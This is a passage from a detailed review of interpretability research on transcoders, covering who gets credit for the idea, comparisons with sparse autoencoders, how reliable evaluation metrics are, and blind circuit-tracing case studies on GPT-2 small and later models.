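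The fellows' start date is also uncertain. Dunefsky and colleagues attribute the work to Nanda's winter 2024 stream and the extension that followed. The main phase of the programme began on 8 January, 16 weeks before the post. The fellows may have started later, or had the idea during the research sprint Nanda used to select his scholars.

One of Dunefsky's comments shows that the project had already been through at least one dead end. A reader had asked whether the fellows planned to train sparse networks at several layers at once and penalise the connections between them, so that each feature would depend on only a few others. Dunefsky had tried something similar with a transcoder and an SAE trained on the same MLP layer's output. In addition to the usual loss, he penalised the total size of the transcoder features' connections to the SAE features. In simplified notation, the extra term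 was

μ · Σ_j ‖W_decᵀ · e_j‖₁

where e_j is the encoder vector of SAE feature j and μ sets the strength of the penalty. The transcoder features were often polysemantic and the connections looked strange, so he put the idea aside. He illustrated the comment with what he called an old graph, but did not give its date.

The two efforts probably overlapped. Anthropic's team was working on the attention version in January, when the fellows' main phase began, and had found interpretable features by then. The fellows would have had to work unusually fast to be at the same point. Anthropic likely started first, though this is not certain, and "parallel" is a reasonable description if it allows for that.

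The reader who asked about sparse connections also mentioned that "we" had been planning to train similar sparse MLPs that same week. When the reader asked about sparse attention layers, Dunefsky replied that he was fairly sure another MATS group was working on them. That group turned out to include Mathwin and Akar. Anthropic had also listed the attention version in January. All of these people were familiar with SAEs and knew that the MLP layer was the next obstacle. When this many people reach the same idea within about half a year, a resemblance between any two projects is weak evidence that one copied the other.

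### How far it was independent

The fellows' work was not strictly independent of Anthropic's, because by the time they published, they had read the January note and spoken to members of the team. They thank Josh Batson and Tom Henighan, along with Arthur Conmy and Tom Lieberum, for helpful discussions in their acknowledgements. Batson was one of the note's four authors, and Henighan was a colleague who had worked on other parts of the same issue. The acknowledgements don't specify when these conversations took place or what they covered, so Batson might have suggested the approach in January or commented on a nearly finished draft in April.

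Dunefsky and colleagues say in the post that they had expected transcoders to perform worse than SAEs, because a transcoder has to account for the MLP layer's computation as well as represent its output. They were surprised when the two performed about equally well. This counts slightly against the first possibility, because the result should not have surprised them if someone at Anthropic had already told them how transcoders compared with SAEs. But Anthropic's team was unsure of that comparison in January, so the fellows could have learned a lot from the team and still not known what to expect.

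The fellows took their treatment of attention heads from Dunefsky's own *Observable Propagation* (2023), their treatment of LayerNorm from Nanda's work on attribution patching, and the error nodes from Marks and colleagues. They adapted their training code from an SAE library by Joseph Bloom. Anthropic's team could have supplied the idea of putting a transcoder in the middle of the analysis, but most of the rest of the method came from other sources.

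Both groups also drew on some of the same earlier work. Templeton and colleagues presented transcoders as a way to extend *A Mathematical Framework*, whose authors included Nanda and Olah. That paper analyses a transformer by multiplying the matrices that write to the residual stream by those that read from it, and the connection d_i · e_j is the same calculation for a pair of features. Someone who knew the framework well could have thought of using transcoders for circuits without reading the January note. Nanda had probably read the note, given his field, but it is not known when he had the idea.

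The fellows' work on transcoders could not have influenced the January note, which appeared before they had published any of it, but it could have influenced Anthropic's later research. The team's main paper on transcoders, *Circuit Tracing*, came out in March 2025, 14 months after the note and 11 months after the fellows' post. The full author list, which Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* gives in its references, includes Henighan and all four people who wrote the January note. The project therefore included people who had trained transcoders before the fellows published. By 2025, they could also learn from the fellows' results and code, but the overlap in authors cannot show how much they did.

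One part of the 2025 design, the use of cross-layer transcoders, has roots at Anthropic that predate the fellows' post. In another note in the January 2024 issue, Brian Chen and Olah described a neuron in a one-layer model that responded mainly to three unrelated kinds of text, including phrases like "many of" and "some of". No other neuron helped distinguish the three, yet the model still made sensible predictions for each, because it combined the neuron's output with information already in the residual stream. They suggested that this may be a case of a more general problem, which they called cross-layer superposition and expected to publish more about. The list of open problems includes a request to outside researchers for a toy model that shows it.

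Chalnev had raised a related worry about features spread over several MLP layers, apparently independently of Anthropic. The fellows' transcoders do not address it, because each imitates a single layer. The fellows' paper may have influenced how Anthropic traced circuits, but in January 2024 Anthropic's team was already considering the concern that led beyond single-layer transcoders.

### How later authors assign credit

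Later papers disagree about whom to credit for transcoders, partly because they are crediting different things. Paulo and colleagues, who compared transcoders with SAEs in 2025, attribute the original proposal to Li and colleagues in 2023 and Templeton and colleagues in 2024, and describe the fellows' paper as the first rigorous evaluation. This fits the dates better than the fellows' own phrase, "proposed, but not explored", because it is consistent with the earlier training runs and recognises that nobody had published a thorough test. "Proposed" still slightly understates the work of both earlier groups. Paulo and colleagues don't credit Chalnev or Nabeshima, although Chalnev had published a direct comparison with an SAE, on a much smaller model and with a discouraging result.

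Researchers who use the 2025 method usually cite Anthropic. Goodfire, an interpretability company, says it set out to replicate *Circuit Tracing* and its companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The page for the open-source library circuit-tracer also names only Anthropic's 2025 papers. Crediting Anthropic is reasonable for attribution graphs built from cross-layer transcoders, but it can give newcomers the impression that tracing circuits with transcoders began in 2025. The MATS fellows had published a working version on GPT-2 small almost a year earlier.

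In a later update, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic described a different kind of replacement for MLP layers. On publishing it, they learned that Oldfield and colleagues had developed a closely related architecture, Mixture of Decoders. They described it as contemporaneous work, added an explanation of how the two methods differed and recommended that readers look at both. In the same update, they wrote that the team had "trained" transcoders in its recent work, without claiming to have invented them.

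In their post, the fellows listed the January note as earlier discussion of the idea, alongside Marks's, and never described Anthropic's transcoders as "contemporaneous". This suggests that they did not think they had invented the transcoder separately, even if much of their work took place while Anthropic's was still going on.

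## Tests of transcoders against sparse autoencoders

Transcoders make circuits easier to trace, but they would not be worth using if their features were much less accurate or harder to interpret than those of an SAE. Dunefsky and colleagues had expected some loss of this kind, because an SAE is given the vector it has to reproduce, while a transcoder has to compute its target from a different vector.

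### The fellows' comparisons

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* compares transcoders with SAEs on GPT-2 small, which has about 120 million parameters, and on two larger open models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. The fellows trained several of each for every model, with different values of the sparsity weight λ. The SAEs reconstructed the MLP layer's output, which was also the transcoders' target. The fellows then substituted each network's output for the MLP layer's, measured the model's loss on 3.2 million tokens of web text, and plotted the loss against L0. The results for each kind of network form a curve, and the better kind has the lower loss at the same L0.

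Transcoders matched or beat SAEs on all three models, and their lead seemed to widen on the larger ones. It is less clear how much of this lead would remain if the SAEs were better tuned. Because they had limited computing power, the fellows used the same learning rate throughout, chosen by trying different values on transcoders. They acknowledge that other settings might have put SAEs ahead. The test also could not show much difference on GPT-2 small, because replacing a layer's output with its average did not raise the loss much. Even a fairly bad imitation of a single layer could therefore score well.

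To compare readability, the fellows took 50 random features from a transcoder for layer 15 of Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE for the same layer, and shuffled them. Without knowing which network each feature came from, they looked at the passages that activated it most and recorded whether they could see a pattern. They called an interpretable feature "context-free" if it seemed to fire on a single token wherever that token appeared.

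| Rating | Transcoder | SAE on MLP inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| – of these, context-free | 6 | 16 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |

A difference of three interpretable features in 50 could easily be chance. The difference in context-free features is harder to attribute to chance. Excluding these, 35 of the transcoder features and 22 of the SAE features had an interpretable pattern that depended on context.

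However, the SAE in this test reconstructed the MLP layer's input, not its output. The fellows chose it because a feature's activations depend only on its encoder vector, and a transcoder's encoder vectors are also applied to the layer's input. This lets the two sets of features be compared on the same input, but an SAE trained on that input has to represent whatever is in the residual stream, including the identity of the current token, whether or not the MLP layer uses it. That alone might account for the extra single-token features. The fellows did not rate the SAEs that they had measured for fidelity, so the two tests used different SAEs.

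Both tests looked at one layer at a time, whereas tracing a circuit usually takes a transcoder for every layer. When the fellows replaced all twelve MLP layers of GPT-2 small, the loss rose from 3.59 to 4.23 nats. When they kept the original first and last layers, where the transcoders had the largest errors, the loss was 4.06. These losses correspond to a geometric mean probability for the correct next token of about 2.8% for the original model, 1.5% for the full replacement, and 1.7% for the partial replacement. Errors probably accumulate across layers, because each transcoder was trained on the inputs that the real layer receives, but in the full replacement its input contains the errors of all the transcoders before it. The fellows considered these results decent fidelity, but they gave no matching figure for SAEs, so the results don't help to rank transcoders and SAEs.

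### The earlier negative result

Chalnev's experiment in *Sparse MLP Distillation* had given the opposite result. Chalnev trained a transcoder on the second MLP layer of the two-layer story model, with four times as many features as the layer has neurons, and compared it with an SAE of the same width. The transcoder's reconstruction error was 3.30, compared with 1.08 for the SAE.

The transcoder's features were also disappointing. About 29% were what Chalnev called neuron simulators, features whose decoder vectors nearly matched the output direction of one original neuron. There was roughly one simulator per neuron, so the transcoder had partly copied the original layer instead of decomposing it. The simulators were active much more often than the other features and accounted for most of the reconstructed output. Chalnev graded the first 50 features of each network from 0 to 4 by how well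 a clear rule explained their top examples. The SAE features averaged 3.18, the transcoder's other features 2.83, and the simulators 1.15.

Nabeshima, who blamed the weak sparsity penalty, had trained sparse MLPs with 20,000 features on a four-layer story model at a range of penalties. Nabeshima estimated that Chalnev's penalty corresponded to one of the lower settings. At a setting 16 times as strong, the simulators had almost disappeared and nearly all the features that still fired looked interpretable. When these networks replaced the model's layers one at a time, they recovered 96%, 93%, 81% and 86% of the loss in the four layers.

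These figures contradict Chalnev's less directly than they seem to. Chalnev had also tried stronger penalties and found that the reconstruction error rose and many features died. But reconstruction error and recovered loss are different measurements, and a layer's output can be inaccurate without much effect on the model's predictions. Nabeshima's model was also probably easier to imitate, since its neurons used the same ReLU function as the sparse network and it had no LayerNorm. The reply shows that a transcoder need not consist largely of simulators, but it leaves open whether an SAE would have done better, because Nabeshima did not train one on the same layers.

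Chalnev and the fellows probably disagree mostly because they set up their comparisons differently. Chalnev used an SAE that Lucia Quirke and Lovis Hendrich had trained with a different sparsity penalty, based on the square root of each activation. Chalnev also compared reconstruction errors without matching the two networks for L0, so some of the SAE's advantage could have come from using more features at a time. The fellows avoided that problem by training both kinds of network themselves and comparing whole curves, though their learning rate favoured transcoders. The models also differed, but size alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because the fellows found near-parity even on GPT-2 small.

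Simulators also appeared in transcoders outside that one small experiment. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 openly available transcoders for models of the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They looked for features whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of a single neuron. These features are usually a minority in a transcoder, but they are active so often that they account for about half or more of all feature activations in late layers. Wider transcoders copied more of the neurons. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, 78% of the neurons had a matching feature in a transcoder with about 32,000 features, and 93% did in one with about 256,000.

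### A reversal, and the skip transcoder

In August 2024, four months after the fellows' post, a team at Google DeepMind published the first comparison on a more modern model, and SAEs performed better. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released hundreds of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models and a smaller set of transcoders. In all six layers of Gemma 2 2B that the team tested, the transcoders raised the model's loss more than SAEs on the MLP output did at the same L0. Nanda co-wrote both this paper and the fellows', so loyalty to one method is not a good explanation for the difference in results.

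One possible cause is that Gemma's MLP layers are gated. In simplified notation, a gated layer computes

MLP(x) = W_out · (σ(W_gate · x) × (W_up · x))

where × multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry. Each neuron takes two readings of the input and multiplies them. A transcoder feature takes only one reading, and above its threshold its activation rises in a straight line. Several features may therefore have to work together to approximate one product. An SAE on the output avoids this problem because the multiplication has already happened by the time it receives the vector. GPT-2 and Pythia have ungated layers, which are closer in form to a transcoder.

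Lieberum and colleagues also suggest that JumpReLU, the activation function they used, may help SAEs more than transcoders. JumpReLU passes a value on unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise outputs zero. They also could not rule out that details of the training contributed to the result. *Gemma Scope* was mainly an SAE project, so its training recipe presumably suited SAEs, just as the fellows' learning rate suited transcoders. A recent review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), still presents the two results as conflicting and lists researchers' tuning of their own method as a confound.

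In January 2025, Paulo and colleagues proposed a change to the architecture that made transcoders more accurate. Their skip transcoder has a linear path that runs alongside the sparse features:

TC(x) = W_dec · z + W_skip · x + b_dec

Part of an MLP layer's computation is close to linear. An ordinary transcoder has to use features to represent this part, while a skip transcoder can leave it to the matrix W_skip and use its features for the rest. On Pythia-160M, ordinary transcoders were more interpretable than SAEs but raised the model's loss more. Skip transcoders raised it less than SAEs did. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) summarises the result by saying that the skip path improved reconstruction without lowering interpretability scores.

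Paulo and colleagues measured interpretability automatically. One language model writes an explanation of a feature from examples, and a second model uses the explanation in two tests. In the detection test, it has to pick out the passages that activate the feature. In the fuzzing test, it sees passages with certain words marked and has to decide whether the feature activates on those words. On the average of the two scores, both kinds of transcoder were generally more interpretable than SAEs with the same number of features and the same reconstruction error. The transcoders' scores also varied less from feature to feature, so fewer very unreadable features lowered their average.

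The skip transcoder's advantage in fidelity at equal L0 needs some qualification, because L0 does not count the skip path, which has almost 590,000 weights in a model with 768-dimensional vectors. Whatever the skip path explains is not in the form of readable features. An SAE cannot use a skip path because its target is its own input, which a linear path could copy without using any features.

For circuit tracing, the skip path costs little. If feature i writes to the residual stream before such a layer and feature j reads from it afterwards, the path adds one more route between them:

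contribution through the skip path = z_i × (W_skip · d_i) · e_j

The connection is still input-independent, but the researcher has to sum one such route for each layer in between, plus the routes that pass through several skip paths.

### Matched comparisons and known neurons

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) reports the most closely matched comparison, using FLUX.1, a transformer that generates images from random noise over several steps and has separate MLP layers for image and text tokens. At each of three depths in the model, the researchers trained three transcoders and three SAEs for each kind of token. All 36 networks had the same architecture and training setup, except that the transcoders received the MLP layer's input and the SAEs received its output. Transcoders had a comparable or modestly better trade-off between sparsity and fidelity in all six settings. The result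 supports the fellows' finding of rough parity and extends it to a very different model, though the same method may not work best for both image and language models.

Results are less favourable to transcoders in at least one practical use. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) describes groups of features that tend to be active together, and tests them in a translation task by suppressing the group for one language and activating the group for another. The method worked less well with Gemma Scope's transcoders than with SAEs. But its developers had designed it for SAEs, and these transcoders came from the release in which transcoders had done worse on fidelity, so it is unclear whether the result reflects a weakness of transcoders in general or only of this set.

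None of these comparisons can establish whether the features are the right ones, because nobody knows the true features of an ordinary language model. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) therefore built a model whose features they could know in advance. It has five layers and writes children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can fire on any token, so the layer's output is a sum of at most eight known vectors. The restriction also made the neurons easier to interpret. They scored 0.866 on an automated test where guessing would score 0.5, while the neurons of an ordinary model with the same loss scored 0.605.

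Korznikov and colleagues then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, giving each the correct number of features and L0. For each neuron, they found the decoder vector closest to the neuron's output direction and averaged the cosine similarities. A score of 1 would mean the network had recovered every neuron exactly. They repeated the test with other sparsity settings, and the table shows some of these.

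| Active features | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 8 per token, as in the layer | 0.709 | 0.465 |
| 4 per token | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| Varying by token (BatchTopK) | 0.701 | 0.411 |

The transcoder also had the lower reconstruction error, at 0.01 of the output's normalised size against 0.038 for the SAE. This is surprising because the layer's output was the kind of sparse sum that SAEs assume, and an SAE with the right decoder vectors could have represented it with the correct eight directions. Korznikov and colleagues think that an SAE can reach a low error with directions that are useful only for reconstruction, while a transcoder must also learn which inputs activate each direction, which rules out many of those solutions.

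One objection is that the test favored the transcoder, because the layer was also wide and sparse and computed each feature from a single reading of the input, so a transcoder could match its form exactly. Korznikov and colleagues reply that the transcoder also outperformed the sparse autoencoder when its number of active features was wrong and it could no longer match the layer exactly. That answers only part of the objection, since a network with four active features per token is still much more like this layer than like the densely active layers of GPT-2 or Gemma. The experiment shows that training on the input-output relationship can recover features that reconstruction alone misses, but how often it does so in a normal model is unknown.

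### What the scores measure

The ranking of transcoders and sparse autoencoders can depend on the measure of error. The fraction of variance unexplained is the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared error from always guessing the average output. It treats all errors of the same size alike, even those that don't affect later layers. The rise in the model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the original output captures the effect on predictions, but only for the token that actually came next. KL divergence compares the model's predicted probabilities for every possible next token before and after the replacement.

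Reconstruction error and KL divergence can disagree sharply. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with a replacement that kept only the most active neurons in each layer of Gemma 3 4B and used a trained linear map to correct the result. This replacement left much more variance unexplained than transcoders did but had a lower KL divergence. The comparison slightly favoured neurons, because the linear map was trained partly for low KL divergence, whereas transcoders are usually trained only for reconstruction. Still, it suggests that some of what a transcoder reproduces makes no difference to the model's behaviour. A difference in reconstruction error like the one Chalnev found between a transcoder and an SAE is therefore weak evidence that one is more useful than the other.

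Sparse probing, another common test, measures how well a classifier can recognise a concept from just a few features. Paulo and colleagues also ran this test, with mixed results, and point out that it suits SAEs better. An SAE should preserve whatever information is in the activations, but a transcoder needs only the concepts that matter for the layer's computation. Sparse probing can also make a method that has learned little look better than it is. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports that a random projection with the same L0 as a real SAE scored 0.744, which could be mistaken for a weak but meaningful result. When Shabalin and Piotrowski probed for 1,500 two-word phrases, individual neurons separated them almost perfectly, with an average score of 0.988 out of 1. Yet the passages that most strongly activated the chosen neurons almost never contained the phrase,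 while those that most strongly activated transcoder features did in 75.6% of cases.

Automated interpretability scores have similar weaknesses. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines 1,001 fuzzing runs on SAE features of GPT-2 small, as stored on Neuronpedia. A rule that only checked whether the middle word of the passage was marked was right 97.9% of the time, averaged over correct and incorrect markings. The language models that had read the explanations were right 83.8% of the time. A good fuzzing score therefore doesn't require a useful explanation. This makes the size of the gap between SAEs and transcoders in Paulo and colleagues' results hard to interpret, but it doesn't overturn their ranking, since the same shortcut would normally work for both and their detection test has no marks to exploit. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), it has also been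 hard to find statistically significant differences between SAE architectures using automated scores, so the scores may not be sensitive enough to detect moderate differences in readability.

A feature may also have a clear meaning where it is most active but several unrelated ones where it is weakly active, which human raters can miss if they look only at top examples. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this on a layer of Gemma 3 4B by measuring how well a judge could tell one feature's examples from another's. With top examples only, the judge did about as well on single neurons as on transcoder features. With examples from the whole range of activation, it did noticeably worse on the neurons.

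The fellows saw a mild case of this in their own work. Judging by its top examples, one feature of GPT-2 small appeared to fire on semicolons in academic citations, but it also fired more weakly on semicolons in other parentheses. Their blind ratings and Chalnev's grades both rest on top examples, so a feature could count as interpretable in either test because a small part of its activity was unusually consistent.

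## Circuits read from weights in small models

The main reason to train a transcoder is to trace how a model computes a feature, which the comparisons with SAEs did not test. The fellows tested this use with case studies on GPT-2 small. Case studies can show that a method works in some cases and reveal kinds of failure that an average would hide, but they give little idea of how often either happens.

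### The rules of a blind case study

A researcher who has already read the passages that activate a feature will tend to look for circuits that agree with them. If the tracing method also produces false leads, the researcher may drop those without noticing, and the method will look better than it is. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, the fellows therefore report nine blind case studies, in which they tried to work out what a feature responds to before reading any text that activates it. All nine features came from the transcoder for layer 8, which is the ninth of twelve because the count starts at 0. There were three rules:

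1. The researcher may not see the tokens of any prompt, and refers to prompts and tokens only by number.
2. The researcher may run prompts through the model and see which features are active and what they contribute, as long as the tokens stay hidden.
3. Anything that follows from the weights alone is allowed, including de-embeddings.

The second and third rules together leave a loophole. Most layer-0 features respond to a single token, so if a researcher sees that one is active on token 36 and looks up its de-embedding, they learn almost as much as they would by reading the token. Seven of the nine studies closed this loophole by forbidding all prompt-specific information about layer-0 features. The researcher could still look up which layer-0 features had strong connections to a later feature, but not whether they were active.

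### Feature 355

The study of feature 355 did not have the extra restriction. The fellows ran 12,800 prompts, found 11 on which the feature's activation exceeded 11, and chose one where it reached 11.91 on token 37. Their path search traced this activation to token 37 itself and to several earlier tokens. They then identified the tokens one at a time:

- **Token 37.** Two layer-0 features contributed strongly, and the top de-embeddings of both were variants of the semicolon. A layer-6 feature that also contributed had its strongest layer-0 connections to the same two features.
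- **Token 36.** A layer-0 feature contributed whose top tokens were years, such as 1973 and 1966.
- **Token 35.** A layer-6 feature contributed. Its strongest layer-0 connections led to one feature for Eastern European surname endings and another for English surnames such as Burnett and Hawkins.
- **Token 31.** A layer-0 feature for the open parenthesis contributed.

In a second prompt, the fellows again found a semicolon, a parenthesis and a year, along with a feature whose top tokens included *Accessed*, *Neuroscience* and *Springer*. They guessed that feature 355 fires on semicolons in academic citations. They then looked at the top examples, which confirmed the guess, and saw that the first prompt contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". They had not predicted that the feature also fires, more weakly, on semicolons in other parentheses.

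If token 36 is the year and token 37 is the semicolon, token 35 must be the comma after the name, not part of the name as the fellows had thought. The layer-6 feature was therefore active just after a surname, presumably because attention had carried the name forward. The fellows could tell from the feature's weights what it was about, but not which token it would fire on.

The fellows noticed that many of the top examples had a comma before the year, but that their analysis had found no comma feature. They compared "(Leisman, 1976;" with the same text without the comma to see whether this mattered. Feature 355's activation was 12.48 with the comma and 12.13 without it, so the circuit didn't need a comma feature. When transcoders replaced all the earlier MLP layers, the activations were 4.86 and 4.91. The comma again made little difference, but the replacement reproduced only about 40% of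 the activation that the circuit was supposed to explain.

### Nine guesses

| Feature | Guess from the circuit | What the examples showed | Fellows' grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 355 | Semicolons in academic citations | The same | Success |
| 1447 | The word "All" | The same | Success |
| 6569 | "Said" or "told" in an interview | The same | Success |
| 4911 | "Though" or "although" opening a clause | The same | Success |
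| 6414 | Largely uninterpretable, sometimes Cyrillic text | The same | Success |
| 235 | Past-tense synonyms of "to catch" | Forms of "caught" | Mostly a success |
| 2725 | Not offering or providing things, perhaps in legal text | The same, in any kind of text | Mostly a success |
| 479 | Phrases like "with a total estimated" | A local context feature | Failure |
| 9030 | Biology as a subject of study | Scientific subjects in general | Failure |

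Feature 479 responds to a kind of passage, in this case one with economic statistics, rather than to a fixed phrase. The fellows studied three prompts. The first pointed to "estimated" and words for quantities, the second suggested something like "with an estimated length", and the third suggested something like "with an estimated annual revenue". Each clue was reasonable, and many of the strongest examples matched the final guess, but the weaker ones often looked different. In hindsight, the fellows thought they should have taken the heavy involvement of attention heads in every circuit as a warning. They had also found connections through attention harder to interpret than those on a single token.

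The search attributed feature 235 almost entirely to the current token, a form of "caught", and missed that the feature also depends on grammar. In the original model, the feature's activation was 19.97 on "He was caught" and only 0.81 on "He caught the ball". The fellows found a mild contribution from "was" only when they looked specifically for paths through that word. When transcoders replaced the earlier MLP layers, the activations were 16.45 and 9.00, which reduced the ratio from about 25 to 1 to less than 2 to 1. Starting from strong activations may have made the search more likely to miss the role of grammar, because explaining why a feature fires on one prompt doesn't necessarily reveal what keeps its activation low on another.

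Five clear successes in nine is a good result for a method that works without reading the text, because a random guess at what a feature means would almost never be right. But nine features are too few for a reliable success rate. If they were a random sample of the layer's features, the 95% confidence interval for the share of clear successes would run from about 21% to 86%. The fellows also graded their own guesses, and not entirely consistently. They counted "biology" for "scientific subjects" as a failure but "synonyms of to catch" for "caught" as mostly a success, and one of the successes was a correct prediction that a feature would make little sense. Both the guesses and the checks relied mainly on strong activations, where features tend to look cleanest.

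### The greater-than circuit

The fellows also applied transcoders to a behaviour that other researchers had already traced. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible continuation is a number above 32. If YY is the start year and p_y the probability the model gives to the two-digit year y, their main measure was

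probability difference = Σ p_y (for y > YY) − Σ p_y (for y ≤ YY)

The score ranges from −100% to 100%, and GPT-2 small scored 81.7%. To find the components responsible, the researchers gave part of the model a version of the sentence in which the start year ended in 01, and measured how far the score fell. They could confine the change to a single route between components. Several attention heads copy the start year to the end of the sentence, and MLP layers 8 to 11 use it to raise the probability of later years. When only this circuit received the real start year, the score was still 72.7%.

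It was harder to establish how the MLP layers make the comparison. Most neurons in layer 10 had almost no effect on the task when patched one at a time. No single neuron could make the comparison alone, because a neuron's activation only scales one fixed pattern of years made more or less likely, while the correct pattern changes with the start year. Added together, the ten most important neurons gave a rough version of greater-than. Hanna and colleagues did not claim a conclusive account of the mechanism.

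The fellows' path search, run on one prompt of this kind, also found features in the layer-10 transcoder that received their input through head 1 of layer 9. The fellows then ran all 100 prompts with start years from 1700 to 1799 and picked out the layer-10 features whose activations varied most. To see what these features respond to, they computed the input-independent connections from layer-0 features through that attention head. The top de-embeddings of the most strongly connected layer-0 features included two-digit numbers. Only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence.

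On the output side, the fellows calculated how much each feature directly raises or lowers every possible end year. The three most variable features respond to start years in certain ranges, raising later end years and lowering earlier ones.

Like a neuron, a transcoder feature can only scale a fixed output pattern. The overall pattern changes with the start year because different features become active. The transcoder analysis added a short list of interpretable features, showing which start years activate each one and which end years it promotes.

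To check that this description was shorter, the fellows ranked layer-10 features and layer-10 neurons by how much their activations varied, kept the top k of each, and set the rest to zero. With fewer than 24 units, features did better than neurons. A handful of features recovered most of the original score, though even the full transcoder did not recover all of it. Adding the 24th feature, number 5315, made performance drop sharply. The fellows suggest this happens because the feature raises the logits for all years about equally, and they also plot the results without it. That cannot be the whole explanation, because their version of the measure compares the years only with one another, so adding the same amount to every year's logit would leave it unchanged. The feature may instead act through layer 11, or through the final LayerNorm, where a large added vector shrinks everything else.

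The fellows ranked neurons by variance, whereas Hanna and colleagues had ranked them by their effect on the task. Feature 5315 shows that a unit can vary a great deal without being useful, so choosing neurons by effect might have narrowed the gap.

The fellows also used a single sentence template. Hanna and colleagues had tried others, and found that the circuit also handles price ranges but is active in some contexts where it should not be. Given "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", GPT-2 small still predicts a later year. Hanna and colleagues left open whether the circuit is a kind of lookup table or reflects a general representation of numbers. Transcoder features that each cover a range of years are weak evidence for a lookup table, because a sparse transcoder has to build any function out of a few units that switch on above a threshold, and would probably represent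 a smoother mechanism in the same way.

### Strong connections and important ones

In the case studies, the fellows used a path search based on activations on a prompt to choose which features to examine, then used weights to interpret them. Using weights for both steps would be more ambitious. To test how well that might work, the fellows took a later feature and ranked all the features of an earlier transcoder twice, by input-independent connection and by average contribution over a dataset. The table gives the share of features that appeared in the top k of both lists.

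| Top k | Layer 0 to a layer-5 feature | Layer 2 to a layer-8 feature |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 30% |
| 20 | 50% | 25% |
| 50 | 44% | 14% |

Two random lists of 50 features drawn from 24,576 would share about 0.1 features on average, so even the worst case, in which the two lists shared seven, is far above chance. The fellows concluded that connections are a decent guide to which features matter across many inputs. The first pair supports this, but in the second, the ten features with the strongest connections included only three of the ten that contributed most.

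The rankings disagree because a feature with a very strong connection may hardly ever fire, as in the earlier example of features A and B. In the citation study, for example, neither of the two surname features at the top of the layer-6 surname feature's list of connections was among the three layer-0 features that contributed most to it on one prompt.

This limits what input-independent analysis can establish, because how active a feature is in ordinary text can't be read from the weights. A researcher can measure each feature's average activation once and reuse it, but measuring it requires data, so the analysis no longer rests on weights alone. The fellows also chose the two pairs because they had come up in other investigations, so it is unknown how typical they are.

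### WeightLens and CircuitLens

Later work replaced the fellows' manual reading with an automatic procedure and applied it to thousands of features. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, describe a method called WeightLens that works through the layers from first to last:

1. It computes a feature's de-embedding and keeps tokens only if their scores are extreme outliers.
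2. It finds the earlier features with outlying connections to this one and adds the tokens already assigned to them.
3. It runs each candidate token through the model on its own and discards those that do not activate the feature.

The method uses no text dataset and does not need a language model to write explanations. But the last step runs the model being studied, because many strong connections were meaningless. For example, a layer-20 feature in Gemma 2 2B fires on the word "all", but the top tokens in its de-embedding are *Penh*, *Gaulle* and *Permanente*, none of which activate it. Its strong connection to a layer-18 feature for "all" correctly indicates that it fires on "all". Anthropic's team found a related problem, interference between weights, in its larger cross-layer transcoders.

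The check can also reject connections that may be real. One layer-3 feature fires on plotting code and has a strong connection from an earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted". Neither word activates the layer-3 feature in isolation, so WeightLens drops both words. The weights cannot show whether the connection matters when the words appear in code.

WeightLens found a description that passed the check for 58.8% of features in the fellows' GPT-2 small transcoders, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. In the two newer models, the share fell in the middle layers, where more features depend on context. The transcoders came from different projects and the outlier thresholds differed, so the model may not be the only cause of the gap. Still, GPT-2 small seems to have been an easy model for demonstrating reading from weights.

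CircuitLens is the companion method for features that depend on context. It takes 100 examples that activate a feature and uses attributions through attention heads to find which earlier tokens contributed. It hides the other tokens, groups the examples by the components they share, and has a language model describe each group. It can also include the words the feature helped the model produce next. For one feature in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the masked examples showed that the seemingly unrelated nouns it fired on named things the text had already mentioned or marked with words like "the" and "this". The analysis takes about eight GPU-hours per thousand features, and up to 12 more if it follows each feature's effect over 15 generated words.

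Golimblevskaia and colleagues scored both methods on Gemma 2 2B using feature descriptions that a language model wrote from top examples alone. Clarity measures whether new text written from the description activates the feature. Purity measures whether the feature activates only on text that fits the description. The last column shows whether strengthening or removing the feature changes the model's output as the description implies. The figures are averages over the ten layers tested, and each method has its own baseline because the sets of features differed.

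| Method | Clarity | Purity | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeightLens | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Top examples | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| CircuitLens | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Top examples | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.04 |

The WeightLens scores fit the pattern of the blind studies, where guesses often held for a feature's strongest examples but missed its other uses. A description built from weights tends to name something that activates the feature, which gives high clarity, but to leave out other things that also activate it, which lowers purity. CircuitLens did not have this weakness when it used the same large dataset as its baseline. With about a hundredth as much text, its clarity fell to 0.43 and its purity to 0.45, so tracing circuits did not remove the dependence on data.

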